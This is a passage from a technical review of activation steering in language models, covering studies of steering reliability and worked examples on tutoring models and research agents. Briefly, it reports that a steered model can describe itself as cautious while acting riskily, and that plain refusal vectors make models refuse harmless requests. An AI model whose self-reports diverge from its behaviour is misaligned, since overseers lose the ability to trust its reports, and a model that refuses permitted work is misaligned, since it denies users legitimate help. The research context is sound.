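| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.7% → 0.2% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

The effects are large, but steering also substantially reduced some models' general performance. The two Qwen models lost about 7 points on MMLU in the truthfulness test, more than the 5 points that even Raj's procedure would allow. The small Gemma model's perplexity rose by 37%.

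Skifstad and colleagues also ran a simpler controller that reacts to the same targets without planning ahead. It cut toxicity on the 32B model to 0.28%, compared with 0.22% for A-LQR, so feedback alone accounts for much of the reduction there. Planning made more difference on the smaller models, and toxicity on Llama was 0.66% with the simpler controller and 0.12% with A-LQR. Neither controller needs a curve, because both use an ordinary difference of means at each layer.

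### From days to personas

Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts they have not yet tested. Days and ages are easy because the model's answer is a position on the curve. Task modes are harder because a mode shows up over many sentences, and it is often unclear what lies between two modes.

The closest test so far is *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), which uses about 2,000 personas from two existing collections, one of them of literary characters. Xu, Xu and Wu used each persona's description, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", as a system prompt and asked the model 40 questions about everyday situations. They took the activations at the end of each answer, subtracted those of the model with no persona, and averaged the results for each persona. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. To steer from one persona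 to another, their method finds the shortest route through these links, smooths it into a curve, and adds vectors from points along the curve. The route passes near personas that the model can already play, and nobody has to order the personas by hand.

They tested ten points along each path in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the quarter of pairs whose route bent most, the curved path gave more consistent personas. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between a persona's answers was 0.72 on the curved path and 0.58 on the straight one. Personality scores moved toward the target in 69% of steps on the curved path and 52% on the straight one. For the quarter of pairs whose route was nearly straight, the two paths did about equally well. Three people who rated 100 dialogues for naturalness gave the curved path 3.82 out of 5 and the straight path 3.41.

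The human ratings matter because a model that kept repeating itself would also give very similar answers. They show a modest improvement in a property relevant to modes. However, the steering test compared the curved path only with other paths through activation space, so a prompt describing the in-between persona might work as well.

To try this with a tutor, a developer would need examples of several stages, such as a small hint, a larger hint, one worked step and the full answer, because the simplest curve through only two averages is a straight line. Before steering along the curve, the developer could divide the length of the route through the averages by the straight-line distance between its ends. On the circle of days, this ratio is 1.38 from Monday to Thursday and 1.03 from Monday to Tuesday. If the ratio is close to 1, the straight vector should be enough. *PersonaManifold* recommends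 the curved path when the ratio is above 1.2, but it uses its own measure of distance, so that threshold may not apply here.

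## Testing whether the steering is reliable

A steering vector can raise the average score for a behaviour while shifting many individual answers in the opposite direction. A tutoring model steered toward hinting might give more hints overall but become more likely to give some students the full solution. Early papers on steering mostly reported averages, which can't show this.

### Ten prompts and one average

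This example uses ten questions, each with one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. The model computes a score for each answer, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the target answer's logit minus the other's, so it is positive when the model favours the target. The numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Without steering | With steering | Change |
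|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| 6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Steering moves the model toward the target answer on seven prompts and away from it on three, and the average change is +0.6. Despite the positive average, the number of prompts on which the model favours the target answer stays at six, because it starts to favour that answer on prompts 1, 2 and 6 and stops on prompts 8, 9 and 10.

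### How often vectors push the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this prompt by prompt. They tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of two-choice questions with two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit difference as a function of strength. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half did.

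Irrelevant details explained part of the variation. In some datasets the vector worked much better when the target answer was B than when it was A, and in others the reverse. Balancing the training questions between the two letters did not prevent this, so the results for each letter are worth checking separately.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 similar datasets, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. They compared seven kinds of training prompt, which combined up to three ingredients: an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, five examples, and an answer letter already filled in.

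All seven kinds raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly the best. Steering moved 29% to 43% of the test questions the wrong way, depending on the kind, and 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should move about half of the questions each way, so on the worst datasets the vectors were no more reliable than an unrelated one.

Vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same dataset often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun also found that a dataset that was easy to steer with vectors from one kind of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others. The results for individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of prompt types they were negatively correlated. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore fail on different questions.

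These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who found a large advantage in reading activations just before the answer. Some of the seven prompt types also use activations from that point, and they did no better than the rest. But Ye and colleagues scored written answers and tuned the layer and strength for each source, while Braun and colleagues used two-choice questions and kept both settings fixed. The choice of training prompt may matter more for written answers.

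Raising the steering strength is a poor way to handle prompts that resist steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference almost every time, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

### Two warning signs in the training data

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be, so a developer can spot a vector that may be unreliable before using it.

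One factor is how well the training differences agree. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the pairs differed by (2, −1) and (2, 1), which average to v = (2, 0). Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with v. If the pairs had differed by (2, −6) and (2, 6), the average would still be (2, 0), but the similarity would be only 0.32, so v would describe both pairs poorly. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

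Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the length of v gives a quick check of how well they align. The average length of the differences divided by the length of v is 1.1 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. In Braun's data, this ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable.

The other property is how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along v. Braun and colleagues project each activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculate

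d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within a group)

If the averages are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and about 2% of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint if the groups are bell-shaped. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the share rises to about 31%. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversals.

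Braun's explanation is that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, so no fixed vector can represent them well. The evidence is a correlation in one model, on two-choice questions. However, Braun also found that adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more, so that ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but did not make steering more reliable. The instruction's shared wording may make the differences more alike without capturing the behaviour any better. A vector therefore still needs to be tested when agreement is high, although low agreement is a reason to doubt it.

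### A method that works on one model may fail on another

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated earlier steering experiments on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They did not test difference of means. They tested three other methods:

- DoLa compares the next-token probabilities implied by an earlier layer with the final ones, and favours tokens whose probability rises in between.
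- A task vector is an activation recorded while the model reads worked examples of a task, such as finding the opposite of a word. It replaces the activation in a run without examples.
- A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on such examples. It is added to the activation in a run without examples.

They tried DoLa on ten models. It raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family its inventors had reported results for, from 26% to 32% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. It also helped Pythia 6.9B slightly. The other eight models stayed the same or got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%.

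The test for the other two methods was whether a vector could replace five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the shares of model-and-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least half and at least 90% of the accuracy the examples gave.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
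| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

These figures are generous, since they use the best layer for each combination. The best layer and the number of heads needed varied widely. Da Silva and colleagues found no general feature of the models' designs that explained which ones failed.

Difference of means appears somewhat more consistent across models. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But this result covers only two models, so a developer who switches models should rebuild the vector and repeat the tests.

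### Reading a mode and causing it

As in the disclaimer study, reading a mode from the activations and causing it by changing them need separate tests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested both with Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts were 100 ordinary requests that each had a slight problem, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 and gave some other response, usually a plain answer, on 58. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

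Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token before the response. On new prompts, the probe predicted whether the model would ask a question, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.72, even though that model had written none of the responses. Some requests were more ambiguous than others, and both models' activations reflect that. A good part of the first probe's accuracy may therefore come from detecting ambiguity in the prompt rather than the model's upcoming choice.

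Steering tests the second possibility directly. Jalal-Kamali computed a difference of means from half of the prompts, rescaled it to length 1, and added it at layer 40 of 80 while the model answered the other half.

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ask a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate rises at every step, which is strong evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. The largest pushes are about as long as a typical activation at that layer (12.1), and Jalal-Kamali did not repeat them with random vectors as a control. The steady change in both directions makes it unlikely that any push of that size would have the same effect, but the control would have settled the question.

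A further test removed the direction at every layer instead of adding it, and used a random direction as a control. Removing the direction reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data and started again, they fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 questions, although it changed the wording of most responses. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped producing a clarifying question and 2 started. In the second half, 18 stopped and none started. Some questions remained in both halves, which suggests that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

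### Self-report and behaviour

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that asking a steered model about itself is a quick test that can give the wrong answer. They steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward risk-taking, using vectors from nine extraction methods. They measured behaviour with two gambling-like games in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

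The nine methods fall into four groups, depending on the source of the contrast. The first group used instructions for a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". The second used the model's own choices in a game, with no description of risk. The third used descriptions of a risk-loving person, and the fourth used broad personality profiles that never mention risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared each vector's effect with the effects of eight random directions in the same model. A vector's score is the number of standard deviations its effect is above the random directions' average. For example, if the random directions' effects have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a vector's effect is 0.13 above their average, the vector scores 6.5. The researchers counted an effect as real only if it scored above 3.5.

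| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors built from descriptions and profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests but behaviour in none of 40. Stronger steering did not remove this difference. The vectors built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but barely affected self-report.

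Game instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from a confound: an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to pick large numbers. When the researchers projected out 12 such shortcuts, mostly to do with quantity, only 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for the vectors built from the model's choices.

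The vectors that change a model's self-reports are largely separate from those that change its behaviour. Vectors of each kind kept 92% to 102% of their effect after everything they shared with the other kind was removed. Kocielnik and colleagues also combined one vector of each kind to move the two measures in opposite directions, which worked in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

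The study covers one trait and single decisions in games, so its results might not hold for longer tasks or for teaching. But it gives a good reason not to build a hinting vector from descriptions of a patient tutor and then check it by asking the model how it likes to teach. Examples of the model giving hints and giving answers are a safer source for the vector, although the vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

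### A test plan

The tests below use hinting as the target mode. They require fresh prompts and come after the layer and strength are fixed. It also helps to write down the criteria for passing in advance.

| Test | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt effects | Compare each prompt with and without steering | Hints increase on average, but many prompts move toward full answers |
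| Unseen prompts | Try new subjects, new system prompts and students who demand the answer | The effect shrinks or disappears away from the training examples |
| Other languages | Repeat the same requests in each language the tutor will use | Hinting increases only in English, or replies in other languages get worse |
| Free-form answers | Let the model write complete replies | The model chooses "give a hint" in a two-choice question, then writes out the solution |
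| Random-direction controls | Repeat the push with random vectors of the same length | Some random vectors produce as many hints as the real one |
| Behaviour as well as self-report | Ask the model how it teaches, then check what it does | The model describes itself as a tutor who hints, but solves the problem |

Measuring **per-prompt effects** requires a fairly large test set. If steering reverses 30% of 50 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 43%. With 500 prompts, the range narrows to between 26% and 34%. For written replies, always taking the most likely next token, as Jalal-Kamali did, prevents random sampling from being mistaken for an effect of steering. Counting how many prompts switched each way is more informative than comparing two percentages.

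Tests on **unseen prompts** should include some prompts that oppose the steering. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly still worked, but the effect was weaker on average. Transfer also tended to be worse when the added instruction had already changed the model's behaviour a lot. A useful measure of transfer is the vector's effect in the new setting divided by the effect of a vector built there. If a vector built on maths questions adds 0.6 to the logit difference in history, and one built on history questions adds 1.2, the ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is low, it may be worth building a separate vector for history. If both vectors do badly, the mode may be hard to steer there.

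**Other languages** need separate results, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used directions from one language to steer text in another, which raised the rate of the intended kind of figurative language from 12.1% to 20.4% on average. The transferred directions often matched or beat native ones in English, Spanish and German, but always did worse in Bengali. Reply quality needs checking too, since in SteerScope it fell more outside English.

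**Free-form answers** can contradict multiple-choice results. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) retested published vectors for three behaviours. The refusal vector greatly increased refusal on A-or-B questions but did not increase written refusals. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic but had no such effect on A-or-B questions. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats, and that result may depend on the model or setup, since hallucination in written answers did not follow the direction of steering in Raj's experiments.

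Scoring written answers usually requires a language model as judge, and the information given to the judge can affect its labels. Jalal-Kamali normally gave the judges a note explaining what each prompt was meant to test. When the judges relabelled a sample, their new labels matched the originals 96.3% of the time with the note and 86.6% without it. A judge that labels whether a tutor is hinting should therefore get the student's question and the tutor's reply, but no information about whether the reply was steered or what the developer hopes to find. A person should also check some of the labels.

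**Random-direction controls** need more than one random vector, because a single one can have a large effect by chance, as happened with Qwen in the disclaimer study. With 20 random vectors, a real vector that is no better than random has a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest effect. With eight, the chance is 1 in 9. The controls should use the same prompts and judge as the real vector.

The developer can measure a tutor's behaviour from the replies the student receives. They can count how many replies reveal the final answer and how many steps the replies give away, and check whether the tutor is still hinting after the student has asked for the answer three times. The questionnaire is worth keeping as a secondary measure, because a vector that changes only the questionnaire answers probably came from descriptions of hinting rather than examples of it.

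## Worked example: a tutor that can be told how to teach

A general-purpose assistant rarely gives a student a hint. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to students on a university AI course. With no instructions on how to teach, the model gave a complete solution in 55% of replies, an explanation in 40% and a hint in 0.3%.

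PIVOT, a steering method from August 2026, gives teachers seven controls for changing how a tutor replies. Each control pushes the model's activations toward one kind of reply, such as a hint or a question about the student's own working. The controls clearly change what the tutor does, but PIVOT does not compare them with a prompt that names the kind of reply, so its results do not show that steering is needed.

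### Seven moves without opposites

PIVOT calls each kind of reply a tutor move. Suppose a student has to find the speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours, and multiplies the two numbers to get 180. The table lists PIVOT's seven moves with a possible reply for each.

| Move | What the tutor does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Says whether the student is right, then stops | "Not quite." |
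| Pump | Asks for more without pointing anywhere | "What else do you notice?" |
| Focusing | Asks about a step the student has taken | "Why did you multiply?" |
| Hint | Adds one clue and leaves most of the work | "Speed is how far the train goes in one hour." |
| Prompt | Sets up almost everything and asks for a short completion | "So 120 divided by 1.5 is …?" |
| Assertion | Gives the answer or the full correction | "The speed is 80 km per hour." |
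| Metacognition | Asks how the student feels about the learning | "How confident do you feel about speed problems?" |

An eighth label, Generic, covers small talk and anything off the task.

These moves have no single opposite. Maczan could build the disclaimer vector by subtracting answers without a disclaimer from answers with one, but a tutor who is not hinting could be making any of six other moves, which differ from a hint in different ways. Assertion adds information, as a hint does, but leaves the student nothing to do, while Focusing leaves the student plenty to do without adding information. Either could be treated as the opposite of Hint, depending on which difference matters. PIVOT avoids having to choose by contrasting each move with the moves the model confuses it with.

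The same words can also count as different moves depending on the conversation before them, so whoever labels a reply has to read that conversation. For example, "The speed is 80" is Feedback if the student has just said 80, because it only confirms the answer, and Assertion otherwise.

### Generating, judging and optimising

PIVOT trains the vectors for a move in a loop.

1. **Generate.** The tutor model writes replies to training conversations with the current vectors switched on. Extra instructions ask for the target move, or for moves that are still rare among the replies, so that there are enough examples of each.
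2. **Judge.** A language model reads each conversation and gives the tutor's last reply one of the eight labels.
3. **Optimise.** PIVOT pairs replies that make the target move with replies that make a different one. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors for 50 steps to favour the first kind.

The loop runs five times. Because each round uses fresh replies from the steered model, training concentrates on the mistakes the model still makes. PIVOT's developers also trained BiPO-style vectors on a fixed collection of the same pairs, with the same number of steps. Those vectors produced the target move less often for all seven moves.

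The loss for one pair has the same form as BiPO's, with a weight w added:

loss = −w log σ(β(Δ_target − Δ_other))

where Δ is again the log of how many times more probable a reply becomes with the vectors added. The weight w is larger when the other reply makes a move that the model often produces by mistake. If attempts at Feedback often come out as hints and seldom as questions about feelings, pairs of Feedback and Hint count for more. Compared with equal weights, this helped most moves slightly and Metacognition a lot.

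PIVOT sets β to 0.1. In the earlier BiPO example, where β was 1, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.15. With β = 0.1 and w = 1, the same change in probabilities would lower it only to 0.61. With a small β, the loss therefore keeps falling substantially as the changes grow much larger, so it is important to limit the vectors' size. PIVOT does this with a penalty on long vectors and a maximum length of 6.

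PIVOT uses the same judge to build the training pairs and to score the results, so training could produce vectors that exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge seems to make few. Its agreement with human labels was 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.93 between two people.

The main experiments use Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. For each move, PIVOT learns 12 vectors, one for every second layer from 6 to 28. It adds each vector at its own layer, using the same α at every layer.

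### How often the tutor makes the right move

PIVOT's developers tested the vectors on new conversations from MathDial and ConvoLearn, the two collections of tutoring dialogues they had trained on. They also tested them on StudyChat, which they had not used in training and which contains the university conversations where GPT-4o-mini rarely hinted. Here are the results at α = 1.5.

| Conversations | Intended move | Relevant | Fluent | All three |
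|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoLearn | 88.2% | 96.2% | 93.8% | 78–88% |
| MathDial | 88.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% | 52–75% |
| StudyChat | 80.6% | 75.2% | 86.8% | 43–75% |

The developers scored the three qualities separately, so the last column gives a range for the share of replies with all three. On MathDial, for example, 11.1% of replies made the wrong move, 25.0% were irrelevant and 12.1% were not fluent. If no reply had more than one fault, 48.2% would have failed and 51.8% passed. If the faults overlapped as much as possible, 75.0% would have passed.

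The tutor's main weakness is irrelevant replies. On two of the three datasets, the judge marked a quarter of replies irrelevant, which it does only when a reply leaves the topic or ignores the conversation. The developers say relevance at moderate steering strengths is close to the unsteered model's, so steering may not be the main cause. This many irrelevant replies would still be a serious problem in a tutor for real students.

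Steering strongly affects which move the tutor makes. Without it, the model gets a prompt that defines all the moves and asks it to choose one. Its replies are then the same whichever move the experimenter wants, so the hit rates for the seven moves add up to at most 100% and average at most about 14%. With steering, hit rates usually peak between α = 1 and α = 2. Beyond 2 they decline, and relevance and fluency fall sharply.

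The vectors also work on the base version of the same model, which has had no chat training. The developers trained new vectors for a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. The tests on both models used a smaller set of 30 conversations.

| Move | 9B base, intended move | 9B base, relevant | 4B, intended move | 4B, relevant | 4B, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 85.5% | 68.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 91.6% |
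| Pump | 93.9% | 90.2% | 84.7% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Focusing | 93.9% | 89.8% | 95.4% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Hint | 64.1% | 97.6% | 85.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Prompt | 93.1% | 90.3% | 75.6% | 87.8% | 75.6% |
| Assertion | 93.1% | 90.8% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Metacognition | 99.2% | 99.2% | 61.8% | 58.8% | 71.0% |

On the base model, Hint has by far the lowest hit rate, even after the developers lowered its strength to 1.0, which worked better. A hint has to reveal something without revealing too much, so a slight change in the steering can turn it into another move. On the 4B model, Hint does well and Metacognition is the weakest. The hit rate isn't enough on its own, since Focusing has the best hit rate on the 4B model but four in ten of its replies are not fluent.

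### Which layers matter

To test whether steering 12 layers was necessary, PIVOT's developers also steered at layer 20 alone. They scaled that layer's vector to match the combined length of the 12 pushes at α = 1.5. Steering 12 layers did better for all seven moves, and each difference was statistically clear.

This is good evidence that a push of a given size works better when it is spread across several layers, but weaker evidence that steering at a single layer can't work. A push that large may be too strong for one layer, and the developers did not report tuning its strength or trying other single layers.

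They also removed four of the 12 vectors at a time, without retraining the rest.

| Layers removed | Effect on hit rates |
|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10, 12 | Fell for every move except Metacognition |
| 14, 16, 18, 20 | Fell for Feedback, Prompt and Pump |
| 22, 24, 26, 28 | Fell for no move, and rose for Metacognition |

Vectors trained only for the last four layers were much worse for most moves, while vectors for the first four came close to the full set on several. A developer could probably leave out the last four layers. The early layers may matter more because a change made there can affect every later layer.

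### Adding and subtracting moves

At α = 1, the Feedback vectors produced Feedback only 48% of the time. Most of the other replies were hints, assertions, or Focusing or Pump questions. The developers therefore subtracted some of those four moves at each layer:

h′ = h + v_Feedback − 0.3(v_Hint + v_Assertion + v_Focusing + v_Pump)

The hit rate rose to 73%. Before the subtraction, one reply read "That is correct. The viscosity depends on the temperature and gas content." Afterwards it was just "That's right."

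In a two-dimensional example with one confusable move, the first number represents judging the student's answer and the second represents adding information. If the Feedback vector is (3, 2) and the Hint vector is (1, 4), subtracting 0.3 times the Hint vector from the Feedback vector gives (2.7, 0.8). This reduces the push toward judging by 10% and the unwanted push toward adding information by 60%.

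However, raising α from 1 to 1.5 without subtraction increased the Feedback hit rate almost as much, to 72%. Subtraction would still be better if it harmed relevance and fluency less, but the developers did not report either for the subtracted version.

The evidence for adding moves together is weaker. The judge gives each reply only one label, so there is no hit rate for combined moves, and the developers show ten examples instead. Some are convincing. For example, with Assertion and Feedback combined, the tutor confirmed a student's ranking of volcanoes and explained it. But the judge labelled three of the ten replies as hints, even though Hint was not one of the two moves added.

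### The missing prompt

None of PIVOT's baselines names the target move in the prompt. An obvious baseline would add an instruction such as "use a Hint for this reply" and leave the activations unchanged. PIVOT already uses instructions like this to generate its training examples, so the model must follow them at least some of the time. Measuring how often it does would show whether the vectors are worth training.

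The closest available evidence comes from another tutoring system. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B, an older and slightly smaller model, to use one of six named strategies, including hints, worked examples and asking students to explain their reasoning. A language model judged 180 of the replies without being told which strategy had been requested. The requested strategy was the main approach in 92.8% of them, and no reply gave away the final answer.

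This figure isn't directly comparable with PIVOT's. The strategies are different, and some, such as a worked example, are easy to recognise. The test is also looser, because a strategy only has to be the main approach, while PIVOT's test requires exactly one move. But the figure suggests that a prompt could match PIVOT's hit rates of 81% to 89%, and SteerScope's results suggest the same. So it makes sense for a developer to try naming the move in the prompt first, and to use PIVOT if the model ignores the instruction or teachers need to adjust a move's strength.

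### Thirty teachers

PIVOT's developers also asked 30 people with experience of teaching maths to try the controls. Each one practised with the moves, then used them to guide a tutor talking to a simulated student. Afterwards they compared their conversation with an unsteered one from the same prompt. Twenty-two (73.3%) preferred the steered conversation, three preferred the unsteered one and five had no preference.

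The teachers gave the controls 4.23 out of 5 for supportive replies and 3.77 for having a clear effect. Their choices also made sense as teaching. Hint was popular in every situation, Focusing was especially common when the student was stuck or off track, and Assertion became more common when the student was passive or unsure. Teachers often combined moves, and for stuck students the most frequent combination was Focusing, Hint and Pump. They would probably want to combine moves in practice too, but blends are the part of PIVOT with the least evidence.

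With only 30 people, the true share who would prefer steering could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%. A larger problem is that the comparison was not blind. The teachers had shaped one of the conversations themselves, and the questionnaire called it the "controlled conversation", so they may have favoured it because they helped to make it. The study also can't separate the value of having controls from the value of steering activations, since seven buttons that each added a sentence to the prompt might have been just as popular.

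### Copying a particular tutor

PIVOT needs someone to define the moves in advance. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) instead learned teaching styles from transcripts of online maths conversations between real students and 21 expert tutors, with an average of 74 training conversations per tutor.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the tutors' messages, so that it wrote like an average tutor. At each point in a conversation, they paired what the real tutor wrote with what this model would have written. They then trained a steering vector to make the real message more probable and the average one less probable, with a loss much like PIVOT's. All 21 tutors share one vector v, and each has a coefficient δ that sets the size of the push:

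h′ = h + αδv

The coefficients are always positive and average 1. Training learns a number u for each tutor, and the tutor's coefficient δ is e^u divided by the average of e^u over all tutors. If three tutors have u values of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, their coefficients are 1.10, 1.00 and 0.90. At α = 0.5, they get pushes of 0.55v, 0.50v and 0.45v.

Those invented values are close to the real spread. Across the 21 tutors, u had a standard deviation of 0.106, so most tutors' pushes were probably within about 11% of the average. The vector therefore has nearly the same effect for every tutor. It may mostly make the model sound less like an average tutor and more like a person typing to a student. The only baseline is the fine-tuned model without steering. Giving every tutor a coefficient of 1 would have shown how much the individual coefficients add.

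The measured effect is small. In the middle part of the conversations, where most of the teaching happens, steering raised the average similarity in meaning between the model's messages and the real tutor's from 0.385 to 0.426. A language model judged the steered message closer in style 58.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the opening messages, which are mostly greetings, similarity in meaning fell from 0.392 to 0.321.

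Lee and colleagues read six of the tutors' conversations to interpret the coefficients. Tutors with low coefficients tended to encourage students and explain step by step, those in the middle were brief and corrective, and the one at the high end mainly tried to get the problem finished. This pattern is plausible, but a single coefficient can't describe tutors who differ in two ways, such as warmth and how much they explain. Matching a tutor's style can also lead to bad replies. When the model imitated the tutor at the high end, it answered "Yes" with a thumbs-up to a student who had made a mistake.

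The method could suit a school that wants a tutor to sound like its own staff and has transcripts to learn from. PIVOT's moves are easier for a teacher to understand and choose between. The persona study did not compare its vector with a prompt either, and no people evaluated the results.

### Learning, real students and the next move

Neither study measured whether students learned more. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of language-model tutors. Only ten measured human learning directly, and one of those tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the ten found gains, so such tutors can help. But the review also describes a system that increased students' engagement without teaching them significantly more in the short term than reading did.

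More hinting would not necessarily be an improvement. In the StudyChat conversations, the average level of help students received explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in their exam scores than their prior results and the kinds of messages they sent already did. None of these increases was statistically clear. Almost every reply explained or solved the task, so the data provide little evidence about what hints would have done.

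Another weak point is the simulated student in the teacher study, a language model with a short prompt telling it to answer briefly and not to improve too quickly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones at the same points in real maths conversations. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of response as the real student in 50% of turns. When the real student made an error, the model made the same one about 2% of the time. Fine-tuned models matched the kind of response in up to 68% of turns but reproduced at most 8% of the errors. Teachers who guided PIVOT's tutor may therefore have been responding to mistakes that their own students would not make.

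PIVOT also leaves the choice of move to the teacher. A setting stays in force throughout a conversation unless someone changes it, which is impractical for a teacher with 30 students. Ambati and colleagues trained a model to choose a strategy for each reply, using simulated students to find which most often led to a correct answer. On one set of maths problems, the simulated students solved 72.7% within five replies, compared with 66.4% when the tutor always gave worked examples and 18.1% when a prompt asked the untrained tutor to choose.

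In the same test, a tutor that only gave hints scored 8.4%. The score measures whether a simulated student solves the current problem, which favours strategies that do more of the reasoning. A system that chose PIVOT's moves by this score might soon stop giving hints, even if hints were better for learning.

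## Worked example: a research agent that changes how it reasons

A research agent, which is a model that works through a long problem with tools such as search and code, may run for hours with nobody choosing its moves as teachers do for a tutor in PIVOT. It might need to explore at first, test methodically once an idea looks promising, and question its plan when a result doesn't fit. The steering system therefore needs a rule for deciding, from the model's activations, whether to steer, how strongly and in which direction. Experiments on models with up to 70 billion parameters support several such rules. There is much less evidence for Metacognitive Steering, the system closest to an agent that changes how it reasons, because its developers compared its behaviour with an unsteered model's on only two tasks.

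### Gates

A gate switches steering on or off according to the model's current activations. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built one because a plain refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Their rule is

h′ = h + gαv

where g is 1 if the activation meets a condition and 0 if it doesn't. The condition has its own vector c, which comes from contrasting texts, as a steering vector does. To check the condition, the method projects h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. If the similarity is above a threshold θ, the gate opens.

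Suppose c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6, so the gate opens. An activation of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24, so the gate stays shut. But (−3, 4) also has a similarity of 0.6, because the similarity measures how much of the activation lies along the line through c, in either direction. The gate can work only at a layer where the two kinds of text differ in this similarity. An automatic search selects the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold.

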